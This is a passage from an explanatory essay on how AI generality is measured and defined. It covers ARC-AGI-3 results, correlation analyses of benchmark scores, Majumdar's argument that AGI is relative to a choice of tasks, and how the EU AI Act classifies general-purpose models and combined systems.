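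A different collection of specialists, with a separate module for each ability on the list, could in principle score 100 per cent without the modules sharing any ideas. The module for reasoning about new problems would itself have to be fairly general, though. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the score measures coverage of different domains, not how well a system's abilities carry over to new conditions. It also credits the score with fixing the list in advance, so that developers can't pass by choosing the abilities their system happens to have.

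### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC tests concentrate on new problems, following Chollet's view of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use puzzles with coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts an AI agent in simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. The organisers keep some of its 135 games private so that developers can't train on them. In early results from the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, against a human baseline of 100 per cent, as ddxgz reports in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

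By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 99.9 per cent in a different set-up. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the scores of newer models from the results released in December.

| Model | Standard set-up (per cent) | Developer's set-up (per cent) |
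|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | not given |

The set-ups differ mostly in what the model retains. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the developer's set-up, software preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long records so that the model can keep using them. The standard set-up makes it easier to compare models from different companies. But people remember their own reasoning while they play, so the developer's set-up is arguably a fairer comparison with humans. The scores also depend on whether the test measures a model alone or a model together with its software.

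The three specialists would not help with an unfamiliar game. The cheap version would probably score close to zero, and the expensive version would score about as well as its language model alone.

Developers can also build systems specifically for the test. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25 per cent this year, up from 24.03 per cent for last year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, in which copies of a general language model write and test programs that might solve each puzzle. It scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. A much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and no earlier training on other material, scored 35.69 per cent. That model very probably can't do anything except grid puzzles, so a moderate score on a test of general reasoning doesn't guarantee generality. The full set of ARC-AGI-3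 games is harder to prepare for because the games have different rules and goals.

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. It expects to release the test in early 2027.

### What correlated scores show

Researchers can look for a common factor in AI, like *g* in humans, by analysing models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse people's test scores. A group of unrelated specialists would not show a common factor. If a protein predictor, a weather model and a chess engine each scored 100 on their own test and 0 on the other two, the correlation between any two tests would be −0.5.

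Language models are very different. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared scores for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. David Krakauer, a co-author of the emergence paper, calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, and *r* is not negative, this component accounts for a share of

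[1 + (K − 1) × r] / K.

Krakauer found that the share was 90 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from five unrelated tests. Some of this was because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the average correlation was 0.71 and the share was 77 per cent. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found a share of about 66 per cent, which is still more than *g* usually accounts for in people.

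This is strong evidence that language models are not collections of unrelated specialists that each excel at one benchmark, but weaker evidence of a shared ability. Suppose ten companies sell systems like the cheap version, and the richer companies buy better parts for all three fields. The systems' scores on proteins, weather and chess would rise and fall together, even though the parts had nothing in common except the company's budget. Language models released in the same month still differ in size, training data and cost, so removing the trend over time doesn't remove these differences. Comparing models with the same amount of training would be a better test.

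Krakauer also argues that specialisation is increasing. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the differences among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among seven from the next six months. These are very small groups, and Krakauer describes the results as provisional.

Another of Krakauer's arguments is less convincing. After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, and took this as a sign that progress on one kind of task comes at the expense of another. But removing a factor that all five tests share almost equally makes each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero, so when some are positive, others must be negative. The average remaining correlation should therefore be about −1/4 with or without trade-offs, and Krakauer found −0.24. Competition mathematics and graduate-level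 science were still positively correlated, as were school mathematics and coding, and these results are more informative.

A common factor is based on how test scores correlate across a group of models, so it can't show whether one particular system is general. One system has only one score on each test, which isn't enough to calculate a correlation between tests.

### General relative to what

Each of these standards includes a choice of tasks. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that this is unavoidable. Under Majumdar's definition, anyone who calls a system an AGI must specify a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to measure success, and a budget for resources such as computing, memory, time and practice. The system must then meet nine requirements, including success on most tasks, fast learning, transfer, the ability to combine tasks, and robustness to small changes.

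Suppose a system must succeed on 95 per cent of tasks to count as an AGI. A system that can handle proteins, weather and chess but not legal questions passes if all the tasks come from those three fields. If 6 per cent of the tasks are replaced with legal questions, its success rate drops to 94 per cent and it fails. Majumdar claims in the abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes in the tasks can have this effect, but the theorem is weaker. If the system was succeeding on every task, the change has to be larger than the permitted failure rate, here 5 per cent. A smaller change can be enough if the system was already failing on some tasks, though a system that passes comfortably can still pass after a small change.

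Majumdar intends the transfer requirement to rule out a "bag of independent skills". Practice on some tasks must improve performance on new tasks from the same mixture. But the requirement doesn't distinguish generalisation within a field from transfer between fields. If the mixture contains many chess problems, a chess engine can practise on some and get better at the rest. The weather model can do the same with weather, so a bag of independent skills could pass. Excluding it would require testing the system on a whole field left out of practice.

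Whether a system is general remains a meaningful question under Majumdar's argument. A drug's safety depends on the dose and the patient, but we can still ask whether it is safe once we specify both. Majumdar's proof that generality is relative also compares two extreme cases, each with only one task, and nobody would use either as a test of generality. A more useful question is whether a system passes on most of the broad mixtures of tasks that people might reasonably choose.

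Majumdar also argues that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is an AGI. People can still test a particular system. If a system succeeds on 900 of 1,000 tasks chosen at random from a mixture of tasks, its true success rate on that mixture is probably within about two percentage points of 90 per cent.

### What counts as general under European law

Lawmakers need a standard that companies can apply to their own products. The European Union's AI Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many other systems. It excludes models that companies use only for research or prototypes before putting them on the market. The definition does not require human-level ability, so a model can qualify without being an AGI.

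The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. It admits that training compute is an imperfect guide to generality.

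Several of its examples are models that exceed the threshold but are too narrow to qualify. They include models trained with 10²⁴ operations only to play chess, only to forecast the weather, or only to turn speech into text, even though the last of these produces language. The protein model ESMC 6B, whose training also exceeded the threshold, would probably not qualify for the same reason. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is "not an absolute rule" and that the guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

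The Act distinguishes models from the systems that contain them. Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI* explains that a general-purpose AI system combines a general-purpose model with other components, such as a user interface. In the expensive version, the language model is still a general-purpose model when it is part of a larger system, and the protein, weather and chess models are still narrow.

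If the company developed the language model, it must meet the obligations for general-purpose models, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. If it bought the model, those obligations normally stay with the developer, and the company is responsible for the complete system. However, if the developer supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use there, the company takes over the obligations if it sells the system in the EU. If the company trains the model further, for example to choose specialists more accurately, it becomes responsible for the modified model only if the extra training takes more than about a third of the original training computation.

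A system whose small language model only chooses among specialists may contain no general-purpose model. Adding thousands more specialists would not change this, because the Act's definition applies to individual models. Kilov might call the system generally intelligent, and it could also meet Tomašev and colleagues' criterion for a patchwork AGI if its parts together routinely solved problems that none could solve alone. Yet the obligations for general-purpose models would not apply to any part of it. The Act's rules on high-risk AI could still apply, since they depend on what people use a system for. This gap in coverage is also smaller in practice, because companies that want a versatile system usually build it around a large language model.

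The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibitions, wider permission to use personal data to detect bias, and more enforcement powers for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. None of these changes concerns what makes a model general-purpose. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act keeps its basic approach.

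The amendment does affect who supervises combined systems. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. The AI Office would therefore have sole responsibility for the expensive version if the company had developed the language model itself, but not if it had bought the model from an unrelated developer.
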